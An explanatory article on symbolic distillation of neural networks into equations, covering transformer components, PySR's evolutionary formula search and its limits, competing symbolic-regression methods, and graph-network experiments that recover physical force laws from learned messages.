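# Symbolic distillation of neural networks into equations, and why transformers resist it

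## What it means to turn a neural network into equations

Symbolic distillation describes a trained neural network, or one part of it, with a short mathematical formula. A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, which training sets so that the function's outputs match a set of examples. Physicists have used the method to turn such functions into something like laws of nature, and more recently researchers have tried it on language models. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), a paper that accompanies a software package of the same name, describes the goal as a closed-form expression for what a piece of a network computes. A closed-form expression is a finite combination of standard operations such as addition, multiplication, sine and exponential.

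### Neurons, layers and the ReLU

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a constant called a weight, adds the products and another constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A stack of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and the layers between input and output are its hidden layers. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, write the whole thing as one composition:

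F(x) = f_out(g_L(f_L( … g₁(f₁(x)) … )))

Each f computes weighted sums and adds biases, and each g applies the nonlinear function. Without the g's, the f's would combine into a single f, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. If the g's are ReLUs, F is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and F is linear inside each one. Its slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off.

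Two neurons are enough for an example:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

At x = 3 the terms on the right are 3 and 0, and at x = −3 they are 0 and 3. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) uses pairs like this one as building blocks for deeper networks.

### Every network is already a formula

The right-hand side of that identity is both a network, with weights 1 and −1, and a closed-form expression. Substituting any MLP's trained weights into F and writing everything out likewise gives a finite formula that agrees with the network exactly. In the literal sense, then, the network is already an equation. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) note in *Interpretability and Explainability*, a review of methods for making machine learning intelligible, that networks do provide analytic representations, but people who search for formulas usually want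 parsimonious ones.

The exact formula for a neural network can be too large to read. The usual way to measure an expression's complexity is to draw it as a tree and count the nodes, with some operators counting for more than one. If every node counts as one, |x| has a complexity of 2 and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a complexity of 6, though they are the same function. A modest MLP with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and one output has 11,301 weights and biases. Written as a single tree, it has about 450,000 nodes, because the tree must repeat the whole first layer for every neuron in the second.

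An equation can also be short and still be hard to interpret. Marcinkevičs and Vogt report an argument by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton that a linear model with very many inputs is no easier to interpret than a compact network, and that a model's inputs and parameters should have an intuitive meaning. F = ma is useful because m and a are measurable quantities. The product of the 412th and 977th entries of some internal vector is equally short, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. People want a short expression in meaningful variables, so an attempt can fail because the expression is too long or because its variables have no clear meaning.

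Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, give another reason to prefer the short version. By Occam's razor, the simplest formula that fits well is most likely the right one. They use the example of cos(x) and the first terms of its power series, 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24. The two can hardly be told apart using data from near zero, since they differ by little more than 0.001 at x = 1, but at x = 6 the cosine is 0.96 and the polynomial is 37. Choosing the simpler formula assumes that a short true formula exists, which is reasonable for a pendulum but much less obviously so for the functions inside a language model.

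### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and from then on the model keeps one running vector for each position in the text. That vector is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update that one layer (or block) makes to it:

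new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A block adds to the stream and never overwrites it.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has four weight matrices, labeled query, key, value and output in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). At a given position, the head multiplies the current vector by the query matrix and compares the result with the keys of this position and all earlier ones to get a relevance score for each. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values, and the output matrix maps it back into the residual stream.

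The feed-forward layer is a small MLP that acts on each position separately. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with brackets, describes it as a two-layer network. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, puts about two-thirds of all parameters in the feed-forward layers and the rest in the attention matrices.

Many models also normalise the vector before each component uses it. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation to keep the numbers in a standard range. After the last block, the model normalises once more, multiplies by a final matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and applies softmax to turn the scores into probabilities for the next token. All of this is arithmetic with a few exponentials and square roots, so a transformer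 is also a closed-form expression, often with billions of constants compared with eleven thousand in the example above.

This design makes distillation easier because its components have clean boundaries. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. A researcher can record a component's input and output vectors and look for a formula that connects them. However, the entries of those vectors are unlabeled, which makes the search harder.

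Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. Take a passage of N tokens and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the i-th token on the basis of the ones before it. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ )

Perplexity is 1 for a model that gives probability 1 to every token that actually comes next, and 50 for a model that always spreads its probability evenly over 50 candidates that include the right one. Tan and colleagues use the rise in perplexity to measure the damage from replacing part of a language model with a formula. This measure is indirect, because perplexity will barely change if the model hardly depended on that part, however poor the formula.

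### Symbolic regression and symbolic distillation

In ordinary regression somebody chooses the form of an equation and the computer fits its constants. Symbolic regression is a search for the form and the constants together. Given inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, Marcinkevičs and Vogt state the problem as

minimise (1/n) · Σ loss( g(xᵢ), yᵢ ) over all g in G

where G is a set of succinct expressions and the loss might be the squared difference. The search itself usually works by mutating and selecting candidate formulas.

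Symbolic distillation takes the outputs yᵢ from a trained network f instead of from measurements, so yᵢ = f(xᵢ). The search can stay the same, but the resulting formula describes the network and only indirectly the world. The formula is called a surrogate, and how closely it reproduces the network is its fidelity. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) distinguishes fidelity from accuracy for a different kind of surrogate, a decision tree trained to mimic a network. The tree's fidelity is its agreement with the network's predictions on unseen data, and its accuracy is its agreement with the true answers. A surrogate with perfect fidelity copies every mistake the network makes. If the network is within ε of the truth at a given input, and the surrogate is within δ of the network, then the surrogate is within ε + δ of the truth, and it may be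 closer to the truth than the network is.

Fitting equations to a trained network has two advantages over fitting them directly to the data. Researchers can query the network at inputs missing from the data set, as often as necessary and without measurement noise. They can also fit each part of the network separately, and a formula for one part may be far easier to find than a formula for everything. However, the network's outputs far from its training data may be badly wrong, and a formula fitted to those outputs will reproduce any errors.

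*Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presents SRNet, a method that evolves an expression for each layer of a network and thereby one for the whole network. Luo, Lu and colleagues tested it on 12 symbolic-regression benchmarks and 5 classification benchmarks. The SymTorch package can distil a whole model or a single component. The user wraps the chosen part, runs sample data through the model and fits a separate formula to each output dimension. The formulas can then replace that part while the rest of the model remains a neural network.

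Symbolic distillation can target a whole network or one of its components. Distilling the whole network keeps the original input variables, such as masses and distances, but one expression then has to cover everything the network does. A component may compute something simpler, but its inputs are internal quantities that researchers still have to interpret, and even a perfect formula for it explains only one part of the network's computation.

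Researchers searched for formulas in data before they applied the method to neural networks. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, filmed oscillators and pendulums and searched for equations in the motion-tracking data. For a chaotic double pendulum, they recovered the Hamiltonian, the expression for its total energy. They wrote that the algorithm had no prior knowledge of physics. *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2012) disputed this, arguing that, by their reconstruction, the score for candidate laws already had Hamilton's equations or Newton's second law built into it. In 2016, Martius and Lampert instead designed a network that could itself be read as a formula. The neurons in their equation learner compute sines, cosines and products, and training drives most of the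 weights to zero. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) added division. *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2019) put such layers inside larger networks, one of which learned to add two handwritten digits from their images. Distillation in the present sense took shape with *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), which first trained a network on interacting particles and then fitted formulas to its internal functions.

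### What people want the formula for

One aim of turning a neural network into equations is understanding. Tan and colleagues take their standard from physics, where F = ma deliberately leaves out terms for drag or relativity because they would make the equation only a little more accurate and much less clear. A reader with this aim will accept some error to get a formula that a person can work through by hand.

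An equation can also extrapolate better than a network. Far enough outside its training data, a ReLU network's output continues in straight lines, whatever the true function does. Martius and Lampert trained several models on 1,000 noisy points from a pendulum, with angle and angular velocity both between −2 and 2, and tested them out to −4 and 4. Inside the training range, all the models had errors close to the noise level. Outside it, the ordinary MLP deteriorated quickly, while the equation learner had found the sine function and stayed accurate. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius found a similar pattern with more complicated formulas. Every method could interpolate, but only the equation learner with division and Eureqa, a symbolic-regression program, extrapolated well in all cases. These tests favoured methods that search for equations, since a short formula had generated the data.

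Some researchers mainly want to reduce computation. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026) proposes replacing a robot model's learned mass and energy functions with formulas. The derivatives the model needs would then also be available as formulas instead of being computed by automatic differentiation at every use, which could save time and memory. In a language model, the feed-forward layers are the obvious target because they take up so much of the computation.

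The last aim is an object whose properties can be proved for all inputs, not just the ones someone tested. Proving that |x| is never negative takes one line. A proof about a ReLU network may have to handle many more cases, because each pattern of active and inactive neurons can give a different linear function. Montúfar and colleagues state an upper bound of 2^N linear regions for N hidden neurons, which is more than 10^90 for 300 neurons. Real counts can be far lower (a single hidden layer of 100 neurons on two inputs allows at most 5,051), but they can grow very fast with more inputs and layers. Some proposals for provably safe AI rely on the hope of extracting something from the network that is easier to reason about.

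These aims conflict, and a formula that is good for one can be useless for another. Cranmer and colleagues distilled a formula for the density of dark matter from a network. On data outside the training range, the formula's average error was 0.0892, while the network's was 0.142. That is a success for an astronomer but a failure for someone who wants to know what the network will do on such data, because the difference in average error means the formula's predictions differ from the network's by at least 0.05 on average.

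A surrogate may also run quickly but explain nothing, for example if it has hundreds of terms in unnamed mixtures of activations. A formula simple enough to explain the main trend may be too inaccurate to put back into the model.

Proof is the most demanding of the four, because a small average error on samples does not limit the worst-case error. A term such as 0.001/(x − 7.3) contributes at most 0.001 when x is at least one unit from 7.3, but grows without bound as x approaches 7.3. A formula containing it could fit every sampled point well and still violate any guarantee. Even if the surrogate is well behaved, a theorem about it applies to the network only if someone also proves a bound on the difference between their outputs for every relevant input. The alternative is to discard the network and run the surrogate, if it is accurate enough for the task.

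## How the search for a formula works

SymTorch searches for formulas using PySR, a separate open-source program that runs an evolutionary algorithm. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes the algorithm in detail. PySR returns a list of formulas, from short and crude to long and accurate.

### Breeding formulas

PySR stores each candidate formula as a tree, with variables and constants as the leaves and an operator at every other node. It starts the search with random three-node trees, such as 3.2 + x₁, and divides them into populations that evolve separately. By default, it uses 31 populations of 27 formulas each, according to its *API Reference*.

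The basic step is a tournament among 15 formulas, which PySR draws at random from one population and ranks by fitness. The best one wins with probability 0.982. If it loses, the second best gets the same chance, and so on down the ranking. PySR then replaces the oldest formula in the population, rather than the worst, with an altered copy of the winner. Cranmer took this replacement rule from research on the automated design of neural networks, where it kept populations from settling too early on one kind of solution.

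Most copies change by mutation. PySR might change a plus to a times, adjust a constant, add a node, delete a branch or, very rarely, replace the whole tree with a new one. In about 2.6% of cases it uses crossover instead, in which two tournament winners exchange branches. Crossing x₁·(x₂ + 3) with sin(x₁) − x₂ could give x₁·sin(x₁) and (x₂ + 3) − x₂. Later tournaments eliminate the many useless offspring.

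After a long run of tournaments, PySR simplifies the trees with a few algebraic rules and fits their constants. Random mutation is a poor way to find a number like 0.0364, so a standard numerical optimiser adjusts the constants to reduce the error. Without this step, a formula with the right structure but the wrong constants could lose its tournaments and disappear. Simplification has to be occasional because a redundant formula can mutate into a useful one. In Cranmer's example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y, which might be useful.

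PySR also keeps a record of the most accurate formula found so far at each complexity. At the end of each round, a migration step replaces part of each population, by default about 6% with formulas from the record and a much smaller share with formulas from other populations. When the search stops, PySR discards any formula in the record that a simpler one matches or beats on accuracy. The remaining formulas form the Pareto front.

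### Scoring and choosing

The traditional way to favour short formulas is to minimise

prediction loss + λ · complexity

with a fixed λ. The user then has to guess in advance how much accuracy an extra node is worth. PySR offers this penalty as an option, but its tournaments normally rank formulas by

prediction loss · exp(frequency of this complexity)

where the frequency measures how common formulas of the same complexity have recently been in the population. Formulas of a crowded size are at a disadvantage, so the search keeps working on short and long formulas at once.

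To pick one formula from the front, PySR gives each a score based on how much it improves on the next simpler one:

score_j = − log(loss_j / loss_{j−1}) / (complexity_j − complexity_{j−1})

The score is how much the logarithm of the loss falls per added node. A score of 0.35 means each extra node cuts the loss by about 30%.

Tan and colleagues trained a graph network on particles with an inverse-square force and published a front for one of its outputs. In the table below, Δx and Δy are the separations of two particles along each axis, r is the distance between them, m₂ is the mass of the particle exerting the force, and each c is a different fitted constant.

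| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | c·Δx/r³ + c | 0.0687 | 0.102 |
| 14 | c·m₂·Δx/r³ + c | 0.0513 | 0.146 |
| 16 | c·m₂·(Δx + Δy)/r³ + c | 0.0260 | 0.340 |
| 18 | c·m₂·(Δx + c·Δy)/r³ + c | 0.0128 | 0.354 |
| 20 | c·(m₂ + c)·(Δx + c·Δy)/r³ + c | 0.0125 | 0.012 |

The formula printed at complexity 18 has only 16 nodes. A constant factor seems to have dropped out, and the table restores it. The cube is consistent with an inverse-square law, because Δx/r gives the direction of the force and leaves 1/r² for its strength. At complexity 18 the score is −log(0.0128/0.0260)/2 = 0.354, the highest in the table. The next formula adds a small constant to the mass, which reduces the loss by only 2%, so PySR chooses the formula at complexity 18.

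The formula at complexity 16 nearly won despite having twice the loss. PySR's default rule prevents such a choice by considering only formulas whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest, which here leaves those at complexities 18 and 20. The rule matters most when the loss falls steeply at first. For example, if formulas at complexities 1, 3, 5 and 7 have losses of 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, the second gets the highest score, although its loss is ten times the lowest. Even with this rule, the score only locates a bend in the curve of loss against complexity, so the whole front is worth reading.

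### The size of the search space

A small case shows how fast the number of formulas grows. Take formulas with exactly five operations, each of them +, − or ×, and no constants. Such a tree has six leaves. There are 42 possible tree shapes, 3⁵ ways to fill in the operators and v⁶ ways to fill the leaves from v variables:

number of expressions = 42 × 3⁵ × v⁶

With three variables, there are about 7 million candidate formulas, which a computer could test in seven seconds at a million formulas a second. With 32 variables, there are about 10¹³, which would take four months. With 1,536 variables, the width of the residual stream in one small language model, there are about 10²³, which would take four billion years. Researchers therefore usually compress a language model's activations before searching. These counts include duplicates such as x + y and y + x but leave out constants, which would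 make the number of formulas infinite.

Evolutionary search tries only a tiny part of this space, and it depends on incomplete versions of a good formula already reducing the error. On the inverse-square front, the term Δx/r³ helps a little by itself, including the mass helps more, and including the second direction helps again. If no part of a formula reduces the error until all the parts are in place, the search has few improvements to select and does hardly better than random guessing.

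A search is less likely to recover a longer formula. In *Dimension Reduction for Symbolic Regression*, Kahlmeyer, Fischer and Giesen (2025) ran four search programs, including PySR, on 880 named equations from Wikipedia. All four succeeded less often on more complex equations. None recovered Washburn's equation for how far a liquid soaks into a pore, L = √(γrt·cos φ / 2η), which has only five variables.

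Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the input's size. The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, which is to decide whether given whole numbers, each used as often as needed, can add up to a target. Virgolin and Pissis turn this into symbolic regression on one data point, with the numbers as inputs, the target as the output, and addition as the only operator. With inputs 6, 10 and 15 and an output of 31, the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ fits exactly. With an output of 29, no formula fits, because no combination of the inputs adds up to 29. An algorithm that always found the best formula quickly would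 therefore solve the addition problem quickly too.

The problem remains NP-hard when formulas can include constants. To show this, Virgolin and Pissis add a second data point where all inputs and the output are zero, which forces any added constant to be zero. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) describes their approach as limited and gives another proof, based on a problem about trees in graphs.

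The result means that no algorithm can find the best formula for every data set in polynomial time, unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, so a particular search may still succeed, and even the addition problem is easy when the target is a small number. The result also concerns the exact minimum of the error on the training data, with no reward for brevity, whereas someone distilling a network will usually accept a short formula that fits well. In practice, PySR comes with no guarantee, so if a search finds no short formula for a component, there may be none, or the search may have missed it.

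### What the user decides

The user's settings define the space of possible expressions before the search begins, starting with the choice of operators. Using six operators instead of three in the count above would multiply the number of expressions by 32. PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips* recommends using only the operators that the answer is likely to need and leaving out redundant ones, such as a square alongside a general power. For the inverse-square force, Tan and colleagues allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication and 1/x, counted as one node each, and exponentials and logarithms, counted as three each, so an exponential has to reduce the error considerably to be worth including.

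Limits on size and nesting narrow the search space further. Tan and colleagues capped complexity at 25. PySR's *Tips* recommends setting the cap slightly above the expected size, for example 35 for a formula of 30, so that the search can pass through longer forms. The guide also restricts exponents to a single constant or variable and forbids nesting sines and cosines inside one another, which otherwise happens often.

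PySR evaluates candidates on the data repeatedly, so a large sample slows the search, and about 1,000 random points are often enough for a formula with a handful of constants. Tan and colleagues used 5,000 points and needed about ten minutes on a laptop-class chip. Longer runs bring diminishing returns on some problems. In *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (2026), a comparison of search methods, raising PySR's budget from 30 minutes to an hour changed its success rates by at most two percentage points. However, the *Tips* suggest letting a final run continue for up to a week, because an evolutionary search can seem to stop improving and then find a new family of formulas.

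The choice of variables can matter more than any of these settings. Tan and colleagues gave PySR Δx, Δy and r instead of the raw coordinates of the two particles, where r is the square root of Δx² + Δy² plus a small constant. In raw coordinates, each r takes 18 nodes, and the winning formula grows from 18 nodes to 73, far beyond the cap of 25. The transform made the search feasible, but the researchers, not the search, contributed the idea that distance matters.

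Kahlmeyer and colleagues automate part of this step. Their program replaces variables with a small expression that combines them, then tests whether the output is still a function of that expression and the other variables. In Washburn's equation, r and φ appear only as r·cos φ, and one of the four programs recovered the equation after this substitution. On an established benchmark, the method cut the number of variables by about half, and it improved the results of several search programs. An earlier test, from the program AI Feynman, checks whether f(x₁ + a, x₂ + a) equals f(x₁, x₂), in which case only the difference x₁ − x₂ matters. This kind of test suits distillation because a researcher can run the network at the shifted points.

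Bad settings leave visible traces in the front:

- If an important operator or variable is missing, the loss falls slowly over many complexities without a clear bend, as the search builds an approximation out of whatever it has.
- If the cap is too low, the loss is still falling steeply at the longest formula allowed.
- If the search jumps to a complicated formula and stays there, raising the cap gradually during the run can help.
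- If the sample is too narrow, a formula fits it well but fails on fresh points from the same component.

### Other ways to search

Sparse regression avoids the search over trees. The best-known method is SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics). The user writes down a library of candidate terms, such as x, y, xy and x², and the program looks for a weighted sum of them in which most weights are zero. Fitting the weights is close to ordinary linear regression, so it is fast, and it suits equations that are sums of a few simple products, as many equations of motion are. But the method can't find a term like 1/(x + 0.3) unless the user has already put that exact term, including the constant, in the library. The library also grows quickly with the number of variables. A library of all products of up to three factors, repeats allowed, has 20 terms for 3 variables, 6,545 for 32 and about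 600 million for 1,536.

Equation-learner networks, introduced above with Martius and Lampert, use gradient descent instead of searching over trees. A recent example is *SMILE* (Montazerin, Ortega and Srivastava, 2026), in which each hidden layer has five neurons that compute a sine, a product, the identity, a logarithm and an exponential. The product neuron has trainable exponents, so it can represent x₁/x₂ or √x on its own. After training, the program removes the connections that matter least, refits the remaining coefficients and rounds them. Montazerin and colleagues report that SMILE takes minutes while competing methods take hours, and that it recovered the most formulas at the highest noise level. Noise is less of a concern in distillation, however, and equation-learner networks can be fragile. In Cranmer's 2023 test on nine historical laws, with five runs each, PySR found the right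 law in 35 of 45 runs. An older equation learner never found the right law, and 29 of its runs produced no usable formula. Cranmer wrote PySR and acknowledges being more likely to find a stable setup for it than for an unfamiliar program.

Another approach is to train a transformer on a vast number of random formulas, with data sampled from them, so that it learns to produce a formula for new data directly. Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and each new problem then takes seconds. These transformers do worse on data unlike their training data. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested five such systems on 144 known formulas. PySR recovered slightly more than 45% whatever the range of the inputs. The best transformer recovered 31% when the inputs came from its training range and fewer when they did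 not. Given data for F = qE, the force on a charge in an electric field, one system, E2E, returned 0.998qE inside its training range but 1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E outside it. The second formula is still fairly accurate near the data, but it has the wrong form. This weakness matters for distillation because activations inside a network can have almost any range.

Larger models may do better. *Towards Scaling Laws for Symbolic Regression* (Otte, Franke and colleagues, 2025) reports that using roughly a thousand times more computing power to train the transformer raised the share of exactly solved problems from about 3% to 60%. The formulas had at most two variables and small whole-number constants, and the test formulas came from the same set as the training formulas, with new constants and data. The improvement was predictable on this narrow task, but it is weak evidence of how well the models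 would handle unfamiliar formulas.

General-purpose language models can guide the search instead of replacing it. The model is given a description of the variables and proposes equations, an optimiser fits the constants, and the errors go into the next prompt. *SR-Scientist* (2025) describes LaSR as combining evolutionary search with a library of plain-language concepts that a language model builds up. Language models are useful here because of their prior knowledge. A model given variables named "mass" and "distance" can start from plausible physics. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) argues for keeping evolutionary search because a language model tends to produce patterns from its training, while random mutation can explore any part of the search space.

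*SymbolicLM* (Yao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these methods. The table gives the share of problems on which a formula's worst relative error stayed within a set tolerance. The first set of problems is 119 physics equations from Richard Feynman's lectures, and the second is physics equations rewritten in less familiar forms.

| Program | Method | Feynman equations | Rewritten equations |
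|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | evolutionary search | 63.9% | 34.2% |
| GP-GOMEA | evolutionary search | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| E2E | pretrained transformer | 41.2% | 16.2% |
| TPSR | pretrained transformer with tree search | 50.4% | 24.3% |
| LLM-SR | search guided by a language model | not tested | 33.3% |
| SymbolicLM | language model trained for the task, with refinement | 64.7% | 41.4% |

SymbolicLM beats PySR by one equation out of 119 on the Feynman equations, and by a larger margin on the rewritten equations. The figure for LLM-SR probably understates what the method can do, because Yao and colleagues ran it with a small model and allowed at most 32 proposed equations per problem.

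Stronger language models do better but take longer. In one of the harder comparisons in *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers*, LLM-SR with Google's Gemini solved 61% of problems at about 2.2 hours per formula, PySR solved 50% at about 18 minutes, and a specialised transformer solved 47% at about 12 seconds. On the easiest measure in the same comparison, PySR led with 88%. The best recent results come from *InsightSR* (2026), which adds guidance from a language model to PySR and reports exact recovery of 95% of the Feynman equations. On the rewritten equations it reached 80%, compared with 50% for LaSR, the previous best.

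These benchmarks are easier than distillation because each problem has a short formula behind it, while a component of a network may have none. They also favour language models in a way that distillation does not. Montazerin and colleagues left methods that use language models out of their comparison, citing evidence that the models often recall known equations instead of discovering them. Recall can still help when a network has learned a familiar law and its inputs have physical names. When the inputs are unlabeled entries of a residual stream, a language model has much less information to use, and finding a formula depends mostly on the search.

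## Choosing a part to distil, with force laws as the example

A formula search works best on a function with few inputs and a simple form, but a whole network rarely computes such a function. Researchers therefore look for a part of the network that does, or design the network to include such a part. Networks that predict the motion of particles make a good test, because physicists already know the force laws and can check a formula against them.

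### A network laid out like Newtonian mechanics

Cranmer and colleagues simulated groups of four or eight particles and trained networks to predict each particle's acceleration from the positions, velocities, masses and charges of the whole group. They used a graph network, which treats the particles as nodes and each pair of particles as an edge between two nodes. It contains two MLPs. The edge function takes the properties vᵢ of a receiving particle and vⱼ of a sending particle, and its output is a vector called a message. The network adds up the messages that arrive at each particle, and the node function turns the sum and the particle's own properties into an acceleration:

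message: eᵢⱼ = edge(vᵢ, vⱼ)

acceleration: aᵢ = node(vᵢ, Σⱼ eᵢⱼ)

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. A force acts between each pair of particles, the forces on a particle add up, and dividing the total by the particle's mass gives its acceleration. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), a forerunner of the method, had already matched messages to forces and the sum of the messages to the net force.

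The training data contain accelerations but no forces. Gradient descent adjusts both MLPs together until the predicted accelerations are accurate, and the messages can be any vectors that make this possible. After training, Cranmer and colleagues recorded the edge function's inputs and outputs and searched for a formula for its most important output. The full method replaces both MLPs with formulas, then refits the formulas' constants to the original data because the errors of the separate fits accumulate.

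### Two small searches instead of one large one

Suppose there are N candidate formulas for the edge function and N for the node function. Without a trained network, a search can test candidates only against the final accelerations, so it must test them in pairs, N² in all. With a trained network, it can test each candidate against the recorded outputs of a single MLP, so it needs only 2N tests. Cranmer and colleagues use N = 10⁹ as an example, which gives 10¹⁸ pairs or 2 × 10⁹ separate formulas. At a million tests a second, searching the pairs would take about 32,000 years, and searching the separate formulas would take 33 minutes.

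These numbers are only a rough guide to an evolutionary search, but such a search faces the same difficulty. A good edge formula does little to reduce the error in the accelerations until the search has also found a suitable node formula.

Cranmer and colleagues tested the direct approach by running Eureqa on data from six bodies under an inverse-square force. Its formula for the acceleration of particle 2 fitted poorly and did not contain that particle's position. The test probably exaggerates the network's benefit, since Eureqa seems to have had only raw coordinates, while the searches on the edge function also had the separations and distances as inputs.

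Distilling a part separately also helps only if the law divides into the same parts as the network. If a force depended on three particles at once, no formula for a pair would be correct.

### Why the messages are transformed forces

Under certain conditions, the messages have to be the true forces in a different coordinate system. Suppose the network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of neighbours. Let fᵢⱼ be the true force on particle i from particle j, and mᵢ the mass of particle i. With one neighbour,

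node(vᵢ, eᵢⱼ) = fᵢⱼ / mᵢ

With two neighbours, j and k, the forces add up, so

node(vᵢ, eᵢⱼ + eᵢₖ) = (fᵢⱼ + fᵢₖ) / mᵢ = node(vᵢ, eᵢⱼ) + node(vᵢ, eᵢₖ)

Applying the node function to a sum of messages therefore gives the same result as applying it to each message and adding the results. A continuous function with this property is linear, so for a given particle the node function multiplies the summed message by a matrix A(vᵢ). If a message has as many components as the force, this matrix is square. It must also be invertible, or the network could not produce accelerations in every direction. Inverting it gives

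eᵢⱼ = A(vᵢ)⁻¹ · fᵢⱼ / mᵢ

Each component of the message is then a weighted sum of the components of the force. Cranmer and colleagues give a version of this argument that leaves out the masses, and they call it a rough explanation because a real network is only approximately right.

A spring with a natural length of 1 shows what this looks like in practice. Its force has the components (1/r − 1)·Δx and (1/r − 1)·Δy. One of the message formulas that Tan and colleagues recovered was

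(1/r − 0.9995)·(1.856Δx + 0.886Δy) + 0.032

This is 1.856 times the horizontal force plus 0.886 times the vertical force, with the natural length correct to within 0.05%. The constant at the end is harmless because each particle in a group of four receives three messages, so the node function can cancel any constant b that the edge function adds to each message by subtracting 3b.

The argument fails if the messages have more components than the force. With 100 message components and a two-dimensional force, A(vᵢ) has 2 rows and 100 columns, so at least 98 independent directions of the message have no effect on the acceleration. The edge function's output in those directions can be any function of the particles' properties, however complicated, without changing the predictions. A formula for one component may then mostly describe output that doesn't affect the predictions.

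### Restricting the messages

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with SymTorch to compare ways of keeping the messages small. They used four particles in two dimensions and one million samples for each of four force laws. SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a notebook that walks through the experiment, gives the strengths of the forces as q₁q₂/r² for charges, m₁m₂/r and m₁m₂/r² for two laws that depend on mass, and r − 1 for the spring. For each law, the researchers trained five variants of the network:

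- The standard network has messages with 100 components and no restriction.
- The bottleneck network has messages with only two components, the same number as the force.
- The L1 network has 100 components, but its training adds a penalty proportional to their absolute values, which pushes most of them towards zero.
- The KL network draws each of its 100 components from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the edge function computes. A penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, pulls every distribution towards the same standard one, so a component carries information only if this improves the predictions enough.
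- The pruning network starts with many components. During the first 65% of training, the program switches off the ones that vary least, until two remain.

PySR then searched for a formula for each of the two most important message components, giving eight formulas per variant. The table also includes the 2020 results, for which Cranmer and colleagues counted whole force laws, in two and three dimensions, instead of single messages. "Partial" formulas have the right form but lack Δx or Δy, or contain a stray constant. The error is the average error in the predicted accelerations under the 1/r force.

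| Variant | Laws recovered, 2020 (of 8) | Messages recovered, 2026 (of 8) | Of these, partial | Error, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Bottleneck | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| L1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.32 |
| KL | 4 | 4 | 4 | 15.40 |
| Pruning | not tested | 8 | 2 | 0.28 |

Where the bottleneck and KL networks gave partial formulas, one message contains only Δx and the other only Δy, so the two together still contain the whole force. But the standard network's two spring messages both contain only Δy, so the horizontal force must be somewhere among the other 98 components.

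The standard and bottleneck networks predict almost equally well, but the search recovered twice as many messages from the bottleneck network. A researcher could not tell from prediction error alone which network would yield the force law. Cranmer and colleagues showed the difference more directly in 2020 by fitting the main message components with weighted sums of the true force components. These sums explained less than 4% of the variation for the standard networks and about 95% or more for the bottleneck networks. The KL result is harder to interpret because those networks also predicted badly, so poor training may explain some of the failures.

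Such restrictions are inductive biases, and the network has several others. The graph network's design builds in the assumptions that particles interact in pairs, that every pair obeys the same law and that the effects add up. During training, Cranmer and colleagues also shifted all the particles by the same random amount, which favours functions that depend only on relative positions. All these assumptions are true of Newtonian forces, and the method needs most of them. Tan and colleagues contrast the method with transformers trained on planetary orbits, which made accurate predictions but did not recover Newton's law.

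The user of a bottleneck must also know how many components the force has. Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to avoid this, but in SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* the user sets the final number of components before training. Someone who did not know the number would have to try several. The L1 penalty can be used without knowing the number, but it is less reliable. In 2020 it failed for charged particles in both two and three dimensions, although those networks predicted about as well as the others.

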